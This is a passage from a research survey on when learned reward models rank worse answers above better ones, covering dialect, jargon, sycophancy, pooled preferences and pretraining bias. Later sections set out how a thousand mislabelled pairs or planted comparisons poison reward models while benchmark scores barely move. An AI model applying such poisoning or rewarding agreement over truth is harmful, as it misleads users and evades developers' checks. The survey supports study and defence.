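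Disagreement above 50% means pairwise accuracy below 50%, so the reward models could be inverted on jargon and vagueness, but the evidence is uncertain. With 100 pairs per feature, the margin of error is about ten points, so results just above 50% could easily be chance. Annotators could also answer "Tie", and the disagreement formula counts every pair without a majority for the jargon-filled or vague answer as a vote against it. This makes people look more opposed to the feature than they were.

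The third reason matters most. The answers in these pairs differ in little besides the chosen feature, but two real answers usually also differ in content, which can outweigh the feature. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the reward for jargon and vagueness has the wrong sign, but it does not show that the models rank real answers backwards on any topic.

The sign still matters because it indicates which way a policy will drift when its answers are otherwise about equal. In a sample of the training data, the original annotators slightly preferred jargon, choosing the answer with it 54.4% of the time when only one answer had it. The trained models' preference for jargon was considerably stronger, so it didn't simply reflect the annotators' preference.

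### Lower accuracy on dialect

The best-known study of dialect, *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025), found a disadvantage but no inversion. It examined African American Language, a variety of English that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak. The researchers used software to rewrite 1,843 comparisons from the original RewardBench in the dialect, including the prompts and both answers. The software changes grammar, for example by dropping "is" from "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", and spells some words as speakers pronounce them.

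All 17 reward models were less accurate on the rewritten text. The drop averaged four percentage points, with a maximum of seven, and was statistically significant for 12 models. Even the least accurate model was right about 64% of the time, so none was close to inverted overall.

In individual cases, the ranking did flip. One reward model scored a refusal higher when the question about the PIN was in mainstream English, but scored an answer that gave out the PIN higher in the rewritten version. Any accuracy drop consists of cases like this, and they amount to an inversion only if they are the majority in some describable part of the data. The study doesn't identify such a part.

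Some of the drop may come from the rewriting. When the tool's developers asked speakers of the dialect to rate how natural its output was, the average was 3.01 out of 5, although ratings for preserved meaning were high. Mire and colleagues also kept the original labels, assuming that people's preferences would stay the same, instead of collecting new judgments from speakers.

The study also found that all 17 models gave lower raw scores to answers in African American Language than to their mainstream counterparts, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. But on 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or translated, six models scored the mainstream version significantly higher, nine scored the dialect version higher, and two showed no significant difference. Neither test is ideal, and the texts in the second were mostly social media posts without prompts, which the models don't usually score.

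A reward model that scores dialect answers lower is inverted only if people prefer those answers. When the prompt was written in the dialect, every model scored a mainstream reply above a reply in the same dialect. People who speak the dialect may also prefer the mainstream reply. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used it as less desirable than one that used standard English. Without preference labels from speakers of the dialect, nobody can say whether the reward models have this order backwards.

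### Lower accuracy on difficult robot tasks

Robot reward models are less accurate on harder tasks, but their average accuracy on each type of task stays above chance. *Position* compared three such models' judgments with human evaluators' scores for real robot recordings. One model was GPT-5 prompted to judge the video, and the other two were trained specifically for robotics. Accuracy was 0.72 to 0.77 for picking up and placing objects, in the low to mid 0.60s for turning objects and pouring, and 0.52 to 0.62 for using tools.

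A reward model that scores 0.52 on tool use is nearly useless there, but that score is not evidence that following the model would make the robot worse. The score is an average, so the model could still rank some failures well and others backwards.

In one recording, a robot that had to lift a lid onto a table without hitting a bowl knocked the lid into the bowl, yet all three models gave high rewards. In another, a robot spilled some nuts outside the plate while pouring them, and two of the models kept raising their rewards. The researchers conclude that the models reward visible progress and give too little weight to damage along the way. If so, the models might score a careless robot that finishes above a careful one that stops early. The study does not report accuracy separately for collisions or spills, so this is a guess.

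### Opinions and identity terms

Many questions are matters of opinion with no correct answer, so a ranking of answers to them can be backwards only relative to a particular group's opinions. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Yang (2025) gave seven open reward models survey questions and converted their scores for the possible answers into percentages. Comparing these percentages with real survey responses shows how closely each model matches each of 60 demographic groups.

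The seven models tended to rank the groups in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between models. The best match was with people from the American South and people with less formal education. Adding a description of a person to the prompt, to make the scores reflect that person's group, had little effect. These results show that the models favour some groups' views over others. A model would be inverted relative to a particular group only if it ranked that group's preferred answers lower more often than not, which a measure of overall similarity does not show.

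Yang also used tests of stereotyping, where some answers do have a correct label. In one example, a Christian and a Muslim fled after a bombing, and the Christian confessed. The question is who planted the bomb. All the models did worse on questions about disabled people than on those about some other groups, such as women, but the errors followed no common pattern. Some models leaned toward the stereotyped answer and others toward "unknown". Most of the data dates from late 2024, and newer models may behave differently.

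In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies (about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, depending on the model) as a one-word answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. For one small model, the top answers were words like "love", "wonder" and "hope". Near the bottom, "blacks" scored −9.25, about the same as "killers" at −9.31. The researchers also found that the models systematically gave low scores to longer phrases that mentioned groups such as Jews and gay people. They suggest that training against harmful text may have taught the models to penalize any mention of these groups.

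This is strong evidence of an unwanted association, but not of an inversion. The word "pathologist" also scored −9.25, which suggests that the lowest scores don't reliably show what a model treats as bad. More importantly, developers don't train assistants on one-word answers to this question. To find out whether the association reverses rankings in practice, someone would have to take full answers to ordinary questions about these groups and compare the model's rankings with human labels for which answer is better.

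*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that a Skywork reward model gave the same response a higher score when the prompt described the user as white or male. A bonus that was equal for every response to a prompt would not affect the ranking, but this one was larger for responses the policy had originally written for white or male users. That difference could change which response ranks higher, and so teach a policy to answer the groups differently. This is still a bias rather than an inversion, because the finding doesn't show that the model ranks worse responses above better ones.

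### What nobody has measured

The largest gap is in human labels for small subdomains. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* is unusual in that it collected new human judgments for the exact features it tested, with 100 pairs for each. That is enough to recognise an accuracy of 35% as an inversion, but recognising 45% as one would take about 400 pairs. Checking 50 topics or dialects at that precision would take 20,000 pairs, with several judgments for each if people disagree. Most researchers instead reuse old labels, as in the dialect study, or choose domains like mathematics where a program can check the answer. The best-documented inversions are therefore where checking is easy, which may not be where inversions are most common or do the most harm.

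There is also little information about how often the known inverted slices come up in use. RM-Bench can't show this, because it gives every prompt the same number of hard and easy pairs. In a real training run, a policy might rarely or constantly produce wrong answers that are more elaborate than its right ones.

The most important reward models are the least studied. Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter reward model was tested on RM-Bench in 2024 and got 56.1% of the hard pairs right, so Christian and colleagues slightly overstated the case when they wrote in 2025 that no major laboratory had openly released a reward model. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not said that they train their assistants with any of the reward models in these studies. Their internal models presumably learn from far more data and may have fewer inverted slices, or different ones, but outsiders have no measurements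 to check this.

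## Why does a learned reward come out backwards on some inputs?

A reward model can become inverted in a subdomain even if nobody tampers with its training data. It may learn a shortcut that fails on those inputs, or learn from labels that are wrong there. It may also merge the judgments of people who disagree, or keep preferences from the language model it was initialized from. Labels swapped by accident or on purpose can also cause an inversion. Knowing the cause helps because more data of the same kind would correct some inversions and reinforce others.

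### A shortcut that fails on part of the input

Suppose the longer answer is better in 80% of pairs in nine tenths of the data, but in only 20% of pairs in the remaining tenth. A reward model that has learned only "longer is better" ranks 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of all pairs correctly, but only 20% of the pairs in that remaining tenth.

The Bradley–Terry loss produces this result when the model can use only length. The model learns a single number, the bonus for being longer, and the loss is smallest when σ(bonus) equals the share of pairs that the longer answer wins. That share is 74%, so the bonus is ln(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05, and the model applies it on the slice too. A model that could also detect the slice would learn a bonus of 1.39 outside it and −1.39 inside it. Its accuracy would be 80% everywhere, and its average loss would fall from 0.57 to 0.50.

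Real reward models respond to much more than length, but results on the hard pairs in RM-Bench suggest that a shortcut can still determine how they rank responses. These results don't show how the models came to favour elaborate style.

A reward model can learn a shortcut because a preference label records which answer won but not why. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a language model so that, on prompts containing "can you", its good answers tended to mention "AI" and its poor answers did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each prompt for helpfulness and harmlessness, and a reward model was trained on the best and worst of each four. Only the winner mentioned "AI" in 41% of these pairs, while only the loser did in 0.1%.

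Hahm and colleagues tested the reward model on 1,000 new pairs in which the answers had similar content but only one mentioned "AI". It scored the answer with the keyword higher in 76.9% of them. GPT-4.1, which had supplied the labels, chose the answer without the keyword in 79.4% of similar pairs. If both percentages hold for the same pairs, the reward model's rankings match GPT-4.1's on at most 44% of them. Because the researchers planted the link between keyword and quality, the experiment shows that sensible labels can produce an inversion, but not how often they do. An inversion could also arise by accident if a model's better answers shared some irrelevant feature.

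Sometimes the labels cover only part of what matters. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI reward model that learned from people's comparisons of how web pages look. In one example, it scored the page with the better layout higher even though its buttons were broken. Good design and working buttons may well go together on most pages, but a model that has learned only about design can't detect when a well-designed page has broken buttons.

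A learned reward can rank one answer above another even when every annotator prefers the second. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* presents a theorem by Ge and colleagues that this can happen when the reward model computes a weighted sum of fixed features and is trained with any of a broad family of losses that includes Bradley–Terry.

Suppose a reward model's only feature is length, and everyone ranks a 300-word answer first, a 100-word answer second and a 150-word answer third. The longer answer wins two of the three pairs, and those two have the largest differences in length. The loss is therefore smallest when the model adds about 1.3 points per 100 words, which scores the 150-word answer above the 100-word answer that everyone preferred. Reward models often adjust their features during training, which can make this error easier to avoid, but later work has extended the theorem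 to richer kinds of model.

### Labels that are backwards on a slice

If most raters prefer the worse answer on some topic, a reward model that fits their choices perfectly will be inverted there. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback), Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when raters' preference for answers that agree with the user makes the learned reward favour agreement over correctness.

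When a user states a false belief in a prompt, some answers agree with it and others correct it. For a pair with one answer of each kind, P is the share of raters who prefer the agreeing answer. The bias statistic B is the average of ln(P / (1 − P)) over all such pairs, weighted by how often the base policy would produce each answer. The logarithm is 0 when raters split evenly and 0.41 when 60% prefer the agreeing answer.

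Theorem 4 in the paper assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can give every answer its own score, and raters whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Under these assumptions, agreeing answers get a higher average score than correcting ones exactly when B is positive. This follows because, under Bradley–Terry, ln(P / (1 − P)) is the difference between the two answers' scores, so averaging it over the mixed pairs gives the difference between the two groups' average scores.

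B can be negative even when raters usually prefer agreement, because an agreeing answer that almost always loses lowers the average score sharply. Suppose all the correcting answers have the same score. Nine out of ten agreeing answers each beat them 60% of the time, while the tenth, which is crude flattery, beats them only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, but B is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so correcting answers have the higher average score. The reward model still ranks nine of the ten agreeing answers above every correction, so its pairwise accuracy against the truth is 10%. The sign of B therefore doesn't determine whether a slice is inverted in the pairwise sense.

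Theorem 5 covers raters who don't follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. Let ε be the average error in the reward model's predicted probabilities on mixed pairs, and suppose that all the real and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. Then

gap in average score ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ)).

With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.1, the term after the minus sign is 0.22. If raters preferred agreement 56% of the time on every mixed pair, B would be 0.24, just enough to guarantee that the reward favours agreement.

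There is some evidence that raters prefer answers that match the user's beliefs. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data in terms of 23 features, then used these to predict which answer people had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness also helped. A preference this weak probably decides which answer raters choose only when they can't easily tell which one is true.

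A second experiment, on 266 common misconceptions, is consistent with this. Crowd-workers without internet access chose between an answer that convincingly agreed with a misconception and one that corrected it and explained why. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions, so it was weak there but not inverted.

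When the correction came without an explanation, however, the same reward model scored the agreeing answer higher 95% of the time, an accuracy of only 5%. The test was unusually demanding because Sharma and colleagues had selected each agreeing answer as the best of 4,096 according to a similar reward model. The bare corrections also contained less detail, so a shortcut such as favoring detailed answers could explain much of the result.

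Shapira and colleagues tested whether three open reward models reward agreement with the user. They used factual questions that included a user's mistaken belief or a challenge to an earlier answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. The correcting answers had the higher average score on most prompts, but the agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30% to 40%. That rate was similar across datasets, and the researchers didn't identify what the affected prompts have in common, so those prompts don't yet form a known subdomain. The study also didn't measure the preferences of the people whose labels trained these models, and the agreeing and correcting answers may have differed in style, which could have affected their scores.

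The choice of raters could matter a great deal. Sodhi and colleagues compared two OpenAI reward models, one trained on choices made by people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on choices made by experts who knew the company's policies better. They translated each model's preferences into written criteria. The criteria from the ordinary users' model favoured accepting the user's premise over questioning it, and valued concrete output "even if minor inaccuracies" came with it. Those from the experts' model put more weight on accuracy and penalised invented details.

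The ordinary users' model may therefore be inverted, by the experts' standard, on questions with a false premise, though Sodhi and colleagues did not measure its accuracy on such questions. The two groups also saw different prompts and answers, so differences between the people may not fully explain the contrast.

Comparing the groups' overall verdicts might not reveal the problem. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examines a public dataset in which crowdworkers and experts judged the same 10,461 pairs of answers from six language models. The two groups disagreed substantially about individual pairs but ranked the six models in the same order.

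Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the preference for agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, since that person may hold the mistaken belief. They did not test this. If they are right, feedback from a chatbot's own users would be especially likely to produce this kind of inversion.

### Pooling people or criteria that disagree

A reward model can reverse a group's preferences even when every label is sincere and well informed. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity or the criterion the annotator applied.

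Their main example is a college admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Suppose 80% of the customers are high-income students and 20% are low-income. The chatbot can talk about campus visits, scholarships or the Pell Grant, which is US government aid for low-income students. High-income students prefer the topics in that order, and low-income students prefer the reverse.

| Topic | Wins against the other two topics | Average win rate | Learned score |
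|---|---|---|---|
| Campus visits | 80% and 80% | 80% | 0.97 |
| Scholarships | 20% and 80% | 50% | 0 |
| Pell Grant | 20% and 20% | 20% | −0.97 |

The learned order matches the high-income students' order and reverses all three of the low-income students' comparisons. Pairwise accuracy is 100% for the first group, 0% for the second and 80% overall.

When the Bradley–Terry loss is at its minimum, each answer's average predicted win rate equals its actual average win rate. Answers with higher scores have higher average predicted win rates, so with unlimited data, a model that can score each answer freely ranks the answers by their actual average win rates. Ranking by average win rate is a voting rule called the Borda count.

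Win rates don't measure how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Suppose that when students hear about the Pell Grant instead of campus visits, each high-income student loses 1 unit of benefit and each low-income student gains 10. The average student gains 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units, but the reward model still ranks the grant last.

The Borda count can also go against a majority's preference. In another example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60% of people rank three answers in the order a, b, c, while 30% rank them b, c, a and 10% rank them c, b, a. Answer a beats each of the others 60% of the time. Answer b beats a 40% of the time and c 90% of the time, so its average win rate is 65% and the learned reward ranks it first. If the developer had collected only comparisons between a and b, a would have ranked first.

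The same researchers tested the effect of pooling two criteria by training reward models on Anthropic's public data, in which some labels mark the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. They then checked how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training.

| Training labels | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
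|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Pooling made the reward model much worse on jailbreaks than training on harmlessness alone, but the model still scored the safe answer higher three times out of four, so it wasn't inverted.

The researchers had to change the data to get this result. In the original data, most of the harmful prompts had harmlessness labels, so a reward model could infer from the prompt which criterion applied. To remove that clue, they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. Pooling is therefore a problem mainly when the reward model can't infer which person or criterion is behind a label.

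One could object, in line with *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, that a pooled ranking reflects disagreement between people rather than an error by the model. This objection is fair for the college chatbot, whose reward model accurately reflects most customers' preferences and is inverted only by the low-income students' standard. It is weaker for answers a and b, where the learned order contradicts the majority, and for jailbreaks, where the developer knows that safety should determine the ranking.

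Some disagreement between annotators may not reflect their values. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators often answer without having a settled view. Annotators may also understand "helpful" differently, with one looking for information and another for emotional support. When the researchers removed the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict about harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. A fairer way of combining answers won't help much if annotators have no settled view.

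### Preferences left over from pretraining

A reward model usually starts as a language model, and some of that model's preferences can survive the training on human comparisons. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten open reward models built from either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They expanded their earlier test of one-word answers to include 54 versions of questions about the greatest or worst thing ever. When the question asked for something good, the Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma-based models did, while the Gemma-based models favored words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends".

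Differences in the preference data can't fully explain this. The gap between a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model, trained on the same 77,000 comparisons with the same settings, narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. Before any reward training, the underlying language models already showed the same difference in the probabilities they assigned to these words.

These results do not show an inversion, since neither "love" nor "success" is a wrong answer. But inherited preferences could cause an inversion on a topic where they conflict with people's judgment and the training comparisons contain too few examples to correct them. Christian and colleagues did not look for such a case.

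### Would more data help?

More comparisons of the same kind should eventually remove an inherited preference, provided they cover the topic. In the experiments by Christian and colleagues, about 100,000 comparisons largely removed the difference between Llama- and Gemma-based reward models. Other cases may take more, since reward models built from a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000. A published pair of Llama- and Gemma-based reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000, perhaps because their training method is designed to preserve the language model's ability to write. Small topics also get little coverage, since a topic that supplies one comparison in a thousand would contribute only 100 of the 100,000.

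More data can correct a shortcut only if the model can learn the exception. In the length example, a model that can recognise the slice lowers its loss by reversing the length bonus there, and more data gives it more examples to learn from. A model that can't recognise the slice will only estimate the wrong bonus more precisely. More data also won't help if it repeats the same accidental link. In the experiment by Hahm and colleagues, more answers from the same language model would have repeated the link between "AI" and quality.

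When raters label a subdomain backwards, collecting more of their labels makes the inversion more reliable. A reward model trained on only a few of these labels may rank answers in the subdomain almost at random, but one trained on many will reproduce the raters' mistake consistently. The theorems of Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited data, so a shortage of labels does not cause the bias they describe.

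Asking more raters about each pair can make the labels more or less accurate. If five raters judge independently, the majority picks the better answer 68% of the time when each rater has a 60% chance of picking it, but only 32% of the time when each has a 40% chance. Sharma and colleagues suggest combining more people's judgments as one way to reduce sycophancy. This should work for misconceptions that most raters recognize, but it would make the labels worse for those that most raters believe.

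More data from the same mix of people also reinforces the effects of pooling, since the Borda result holds even with unlimited data. Changing the mix only changes which group the reward model is inverted for. If low-income students rose from 20% to 60% of the college chatbot's customers, the learned order would flip and the model would be inverted for high-income students instead. To rank the topics correctly for both groups, the model would need some information about who is asking.

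A developer who finds an inverted slice can narrow down the cause by training the reward model on a quarter, a half and all of the data, and measuring its accuracy on the slice each time against labels from a trusted outside source. If accuracy rises with more data, the likely cause is an inherited preference or an exception that the model is still learning. If accuracy falls, the cause is more likely to be the labels themselves or the way the developer pooled them.

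## How little bad data can invert a reward model, and do benchmarks notice?

A thousand mislabelled comparisons can invert a leading open reward model on many kinds of advice, if they are the last data it trains on. Puri and Prakash showed this in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) with two 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward models, one built from Llama and the other from Qwen. Skywork had trained both on 26 million curated comparisons, and the extra thousand lowered their RewardBench 2 scores by only three to five points.

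Bad labels have less effect when they are mixed with good ones. Even then, bad labels that make up a few per cent of the data can be enough to invert a reward model on one subject if they all err in the same way on it.

### A thousand pairs of harmful advice

Training a language model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated tasks. Betley and colleagues described this "emergent misalignment" in 2025, and Puri and Prakash looked for it in reward models.

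Each of their training pairs had a question, a sound answer and a plausible but harmful one. In one example, a two-year-old has just had her first seizure during a fever. The sound advice is to have a doctor see her that day, in case the cause is something like meningitis, while the harmful advice is that an emergency visit is usually unnecessary. The researchers labelled the harmful answers as "chosen" and trained each reward model for one pass over 1,000 such pairs, either all medical or all financial. The questions contained no opinion from the user, so a tendency to reward agreement with the user can't explain the results.

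The test used 799 new pairs from eight domains: medicine, finance, law, careers, relationships, sports, home safety and computer security. One language model wrote the training pairs and another wrote the test pairs, so the reward models are unlikely to have merely learned one writer's style. The table shows the results for the Llama-based model.

| Measure | Original | After politeness training | After medical training | After financial training |
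|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice scored higher (eight domains) | 0% | 9.5% | 87.6% | 97.6% |
| Harmful answer scored higher (open-ended questions) | 0.5% | 0.1% | 16.9% | 36.9% |
| RewardBench 2, overall | 83.8 | – | 78.5 | 79.0 |
| RewardBench 2, safety | 96.3 | – | 85.3 | 89.8 |

The inversion spread far beyond the training topic. After medical training, the model scored the harmful answer higher in 97% of legal pairs and all home safety pairs. Relationship advice was the exception, at 55%, close to chance. After financial training, the figure was at least 90% in every domain. The Qwen-based model's overall results were similar, at 91.5% after medical training and 95.7% after financial training.

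The politeness column is a control, for which Puri and Prakash trained another copy on 1,000 medical pairs where both answers were sound and the politer one was "chosen". This copy still ranked most pairs correctly, so narrow training does not cause an inversion by itself. It did score the harmful answer higher in 9.5% of pairs, and in 22% of the medical ones, possibly because the politer training answers were also longer and less specific.

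A developer who had the original model's RewardBench 2 score might notice a five-point drop. Someone choosing a reward model to download would have no such warning, because both inverted models still outscored the unmodified Qwen-based model, which scored 77.9. The scores for individual domains would not have helped much either. The largest drop was in following precise instructions, and the safety scores stayed high, probably because the benchmark contains little plausible but harmful advice.

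The inversion was also too narrow to be a general preference for harm. The open-ended questions in the table came from Betley and colleagues' study, and the Llama-based model kept the right order on most of them. It was inverted on a question about a husband, which resembles a request for personal advice, scoring the harmful answer higher in 69% of pairs after medical training and 90% after financial training. For a question about historical figures, the rates were 0% and 3%.

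Language models changed less than the reward models when Puri and Prakash trained them on the same pairs. They took the two language models from which Skywork had built the reward models and trained them either to imitate the harmful answers or with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. They counted a language model as preferring the answer to which it gave the higher average log-probability per token. The Llama model preferred the harmful answer in 25% of pairs before training, 54% to 56% after imitation, and 67% to 71% after DPO. The Qwen model stayed below 50% with both methods.

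This suggests that reward models are easier to invert, but the comparison is imperfect. A reward model's output is its score, whereas a language model normally writes its own answers instead of choosing between two finished ones. After DPO, none of 800 answers to the open-ended questions was misaligned, even though the model's probabilities had shifted toward harm.

The experiment also doesn't show that 1,000 bad pairs hidden among 26 million good ones would have the same effect, because every pair in the extra training pushed the model toward harmful advice. The result is most relevant to a developer who adapts a finished reward model with a small faulty dataset, or who downloads a reward model that somebody else has altered. Puri and Prakash tested models from only one laboratory, ran most configurations once, and did not train a policy with the inverted rewards.

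### How the ranking reversed

The mechanism is unusually easy to see because these reward models compute their score in a simple way. The model turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, h, at the last token. It then compares h with a fixed list of weights, w, which acts as a reward direction:

reward = length of w × length of h × cos α,

where α is the angle between them. An angle below 90° gives a positive reward, and an angle above 90° gives a negative one. The lengths barely changed during the extra training, so the angle determined almost everything. The average rewards below follow from the angles and lengths that Puri and Prakash published for the Llama-based model.

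| Version | Sound answers | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.9°, reward 30.1 | 92.8°, reward −7.0 |
| After politeness training | 89.9°, reward 0.1 | 91.1°, reward −2.9 |
| After medical training | 90.0°, reward 0.0 | 89.0°, reward 2.6 |
| After financial training | 90.3°, reward −0.8 | 88.9°, reward 2.8 |

Most of the change happened because sound answers lost reward. Any narrow training, including training for politeness, made the model represent sound and harmful answers almost identically, reducing the angle between the two representations from 27.6° to about 4°. Puri and Prakash call this compression. After compression, a small rotation was enough to make harmful answers score higher than sound ones, and only the harmful training data produced that rotation.

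The timing fits this account, because the difference between the two angles to the reward direction shrank before the ranking reversed. After 10 of the 63 training steps, the difference had shrunk by about 70%, but the model still scored the sound answer higher in more than 90% of pairs.

Compression may make an inversion easier, but the researchers did not show that it is necessary. DPO made the Llama language model prefer harmful answers while moving the two representations further apart. Compression is also a poor warning sign. It shrank the spread of rewards on RewardBench 2 at least threefold, but the harmless politeness training did the same.

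### Errors spread across the whole dataset

Random errors behave very differently from a thousand consistent ones. Suppose people would choose answer A over answer B with probability p, and someone then swaps a random share s of the labels. The share of labels that favour A becomes

p′ = (1 − s)p + s(1 − p).

If p is 0.9 and s is 0.3, then p′ is 0.66. A reward model that fits these labels still ranks A first, but the gap between its scores falls from 2.20 to 0.66. The order reverses only when s exceeds 0.5.

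The label-swapping experiments in *Aligning to Illusions* agree with this calculation. Swapping about 16% of the labels halved the average reward gap between chosen and rejected answers in a model with 86 million parameters. Halving it in a model with 2 billion parameters took about 33%. Accuracy fell far less, dropping in the smaller model by 0.9 points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 with 20%, and 4.5 with 30%. Confidently wrong rankings did not become more common, so the signal weakened without reversing.

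Accuracy can fall this little even when many rankings change. With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller model changed its ranking of 11.3% of the test pairs. Since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, about 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. If the new mistakes were concentrated on one topic, they could invert the model on that topic. The study did not check for this.

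It did find that the choice of pairs matters a great deal. Swapping the 30% of labels on which a reward model's scores were furthest apart left the signal largely intact and changed the smaller model's ranking on 23% of test pairs. Swapping the 30% on which the scores were closest nearly destroyed the signal and changed the ranking on 40% of test pairs, close to the 44% changed by swapping half of all labels at random. Honest mistakes probably also fall mostly on close calls, which would make them more damaging than random ones.

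The effect on best-of-N was also hard to see from the reward model's own scores. With clean labels, choosing the best of 64 answers raised the average reference score by 0.335. With half the labels swapped, the reference score didn't rise, but the corrupted model's own scores for the answers it chose kept rising as N grew. The reference scores came from the clean reward model, so they don't measure what people would think of the answers.

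Large numbers of wrong labels can go unnoticed. In another experiment from *Aligning to Illusions*, 50 crowdworkers chose between pairs of answers and then explained some of their choices. In 200 cases, the next page showed the rejected answer as the one they had chosen, and they missed the swap 91% of the time. The paper also describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset. People found it only by inspecting the data months after its release, and correcting the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

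Statistical tests can detect even 10% random swaps, but they require either several trained reward models or one known to be clean, and most developers have neither.

Ordinary noise may do little harm if the labels also record how much better one answer is. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models on a seven-point scale from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". Performance was about the same as with clean data when 25% of the labels were replaced with random ones, and the models still learned something useful at 50%. Only three of the seven replacements favour the wrong answer, so replacing 25% of the labels reverses only about 11%.

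### Errors concentrated on one topic

The same formula shows why concentrated errors are more dangerous. If the reward model can recognise a slice of the data, its ranking there depends on the share of wrong labels within that slice. For example, if a topic makes up 2% of the data and 60% of its labels are wrong, those errors are only 1.2% of all labels. But where people would choose the better answer 90% of the time, the recorded labels favour it only 42% of the time, so a model that fits them will rank the worse answer higher.

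Errors like this can be deliberate. An annotator might label in bad faith, a contributor might add misleading comparisons to a public dataset, or a training service might alter its customers' data. According to *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025), the most realistic case is arguably an annotator who can change only the labels. Someone could also publish an altered reward model. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tests a deliberately poisoned one that is already available for download.

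In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, Entezami and Naseh (2025) studied a dishonest training service. They used 6,192 comparisons from Anthropic's public data, about a quarter of which contained hate speech, and swapped some or all of the labels in that quarter. Swapping all of them lowered the accuracy of a small reward model built from DistilBERT from 65.7% to 59.1%, and that of one built from GPT-2 from 66.7% to 63.4%.

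The study doesn't report accuracy on the targeted topic, but we can estimate it. If the topic also made up a quarter of the test set and accuracy elsewhere did not change, accuracy on the topic fell to about 39% for the DistilBERT model and about 54% for the GPT-2 model, so only the DistilBERT model would be inverted. The altered models also gave higher scores to a separate collection of texts related to hate speech, and policies trained with them shifted too. But these models were tiny by current standards, and swapping a quarter of all labels is a large intervention.

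Smaller interventions can also damage a reward model. *SAFER* (2025), a study of reward models' internal features, swapped between 0.5% and 5% of labels, choosing ones relevant to safety. The models became worse at judging safety, but at some of these levels their performance on ordinary chat stayed about the same. This makes the damage hard to notice with a general test, though the damage may not have amounted to an inversion.

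The clearest reversal came from adding new comparisons instead of swapping old labels. Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (*Best-of-Venom*, 2024) tried to make reward models favour answers that mentioned a particular company or group positively or negatively. They added a small number of comparisons to two public datasets and compared the planted answers with the ones people had originally preferred.

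| Dataset | Comparisons added | Ordinary accuracy, before and after | Planted answer scored above the preferred one, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness data | 2,000 (4.6%) | 71.8% → 71.8% | 22% → 88% |
| Stanford Human Preferences (Reddit) | 3,500 (1%) | 72.6% → 72.7% | 65% → 90% |

An ordinary accuracy test would have revealed nothing in either case. On Anthropic's data, the reward model went from usually rejecting the planted answers to nearly always favouring them. The Reddit result is less striking because even the clean model usually scored the planted answers higher. A language model had written the planted answers to resemble the preferred ones, and nobody asked people to compare the two kinds directly, so we don't know exactly how far either model departed from human judgment.

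The close resemblance also made the planted comparisons hard to detect. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that training the reward model and the language model on separate data is a partial defence.

### When a given number of flips cannot succeed

A mathematical proof can sometimes rule out an attack of a given size. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) gives such proofs for DPO when the policy scores each answer with a weighted sum of fixed features. In this setting, swapping a given label changes the training gradient (the correction that training makes to the weights) by the same amount, whatever the policy has already learned.

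Suppose an attacker wants training to end at a particular policy. At that policy, the clean data would still push the weights away with some total force G, which is the length of the gradient there. The swapped labels have to cancel this force, and each can contribute at most 2β, where β is a DPO setting. To reach the target exactly, therefore,

number of flips ≥ G / (2β).

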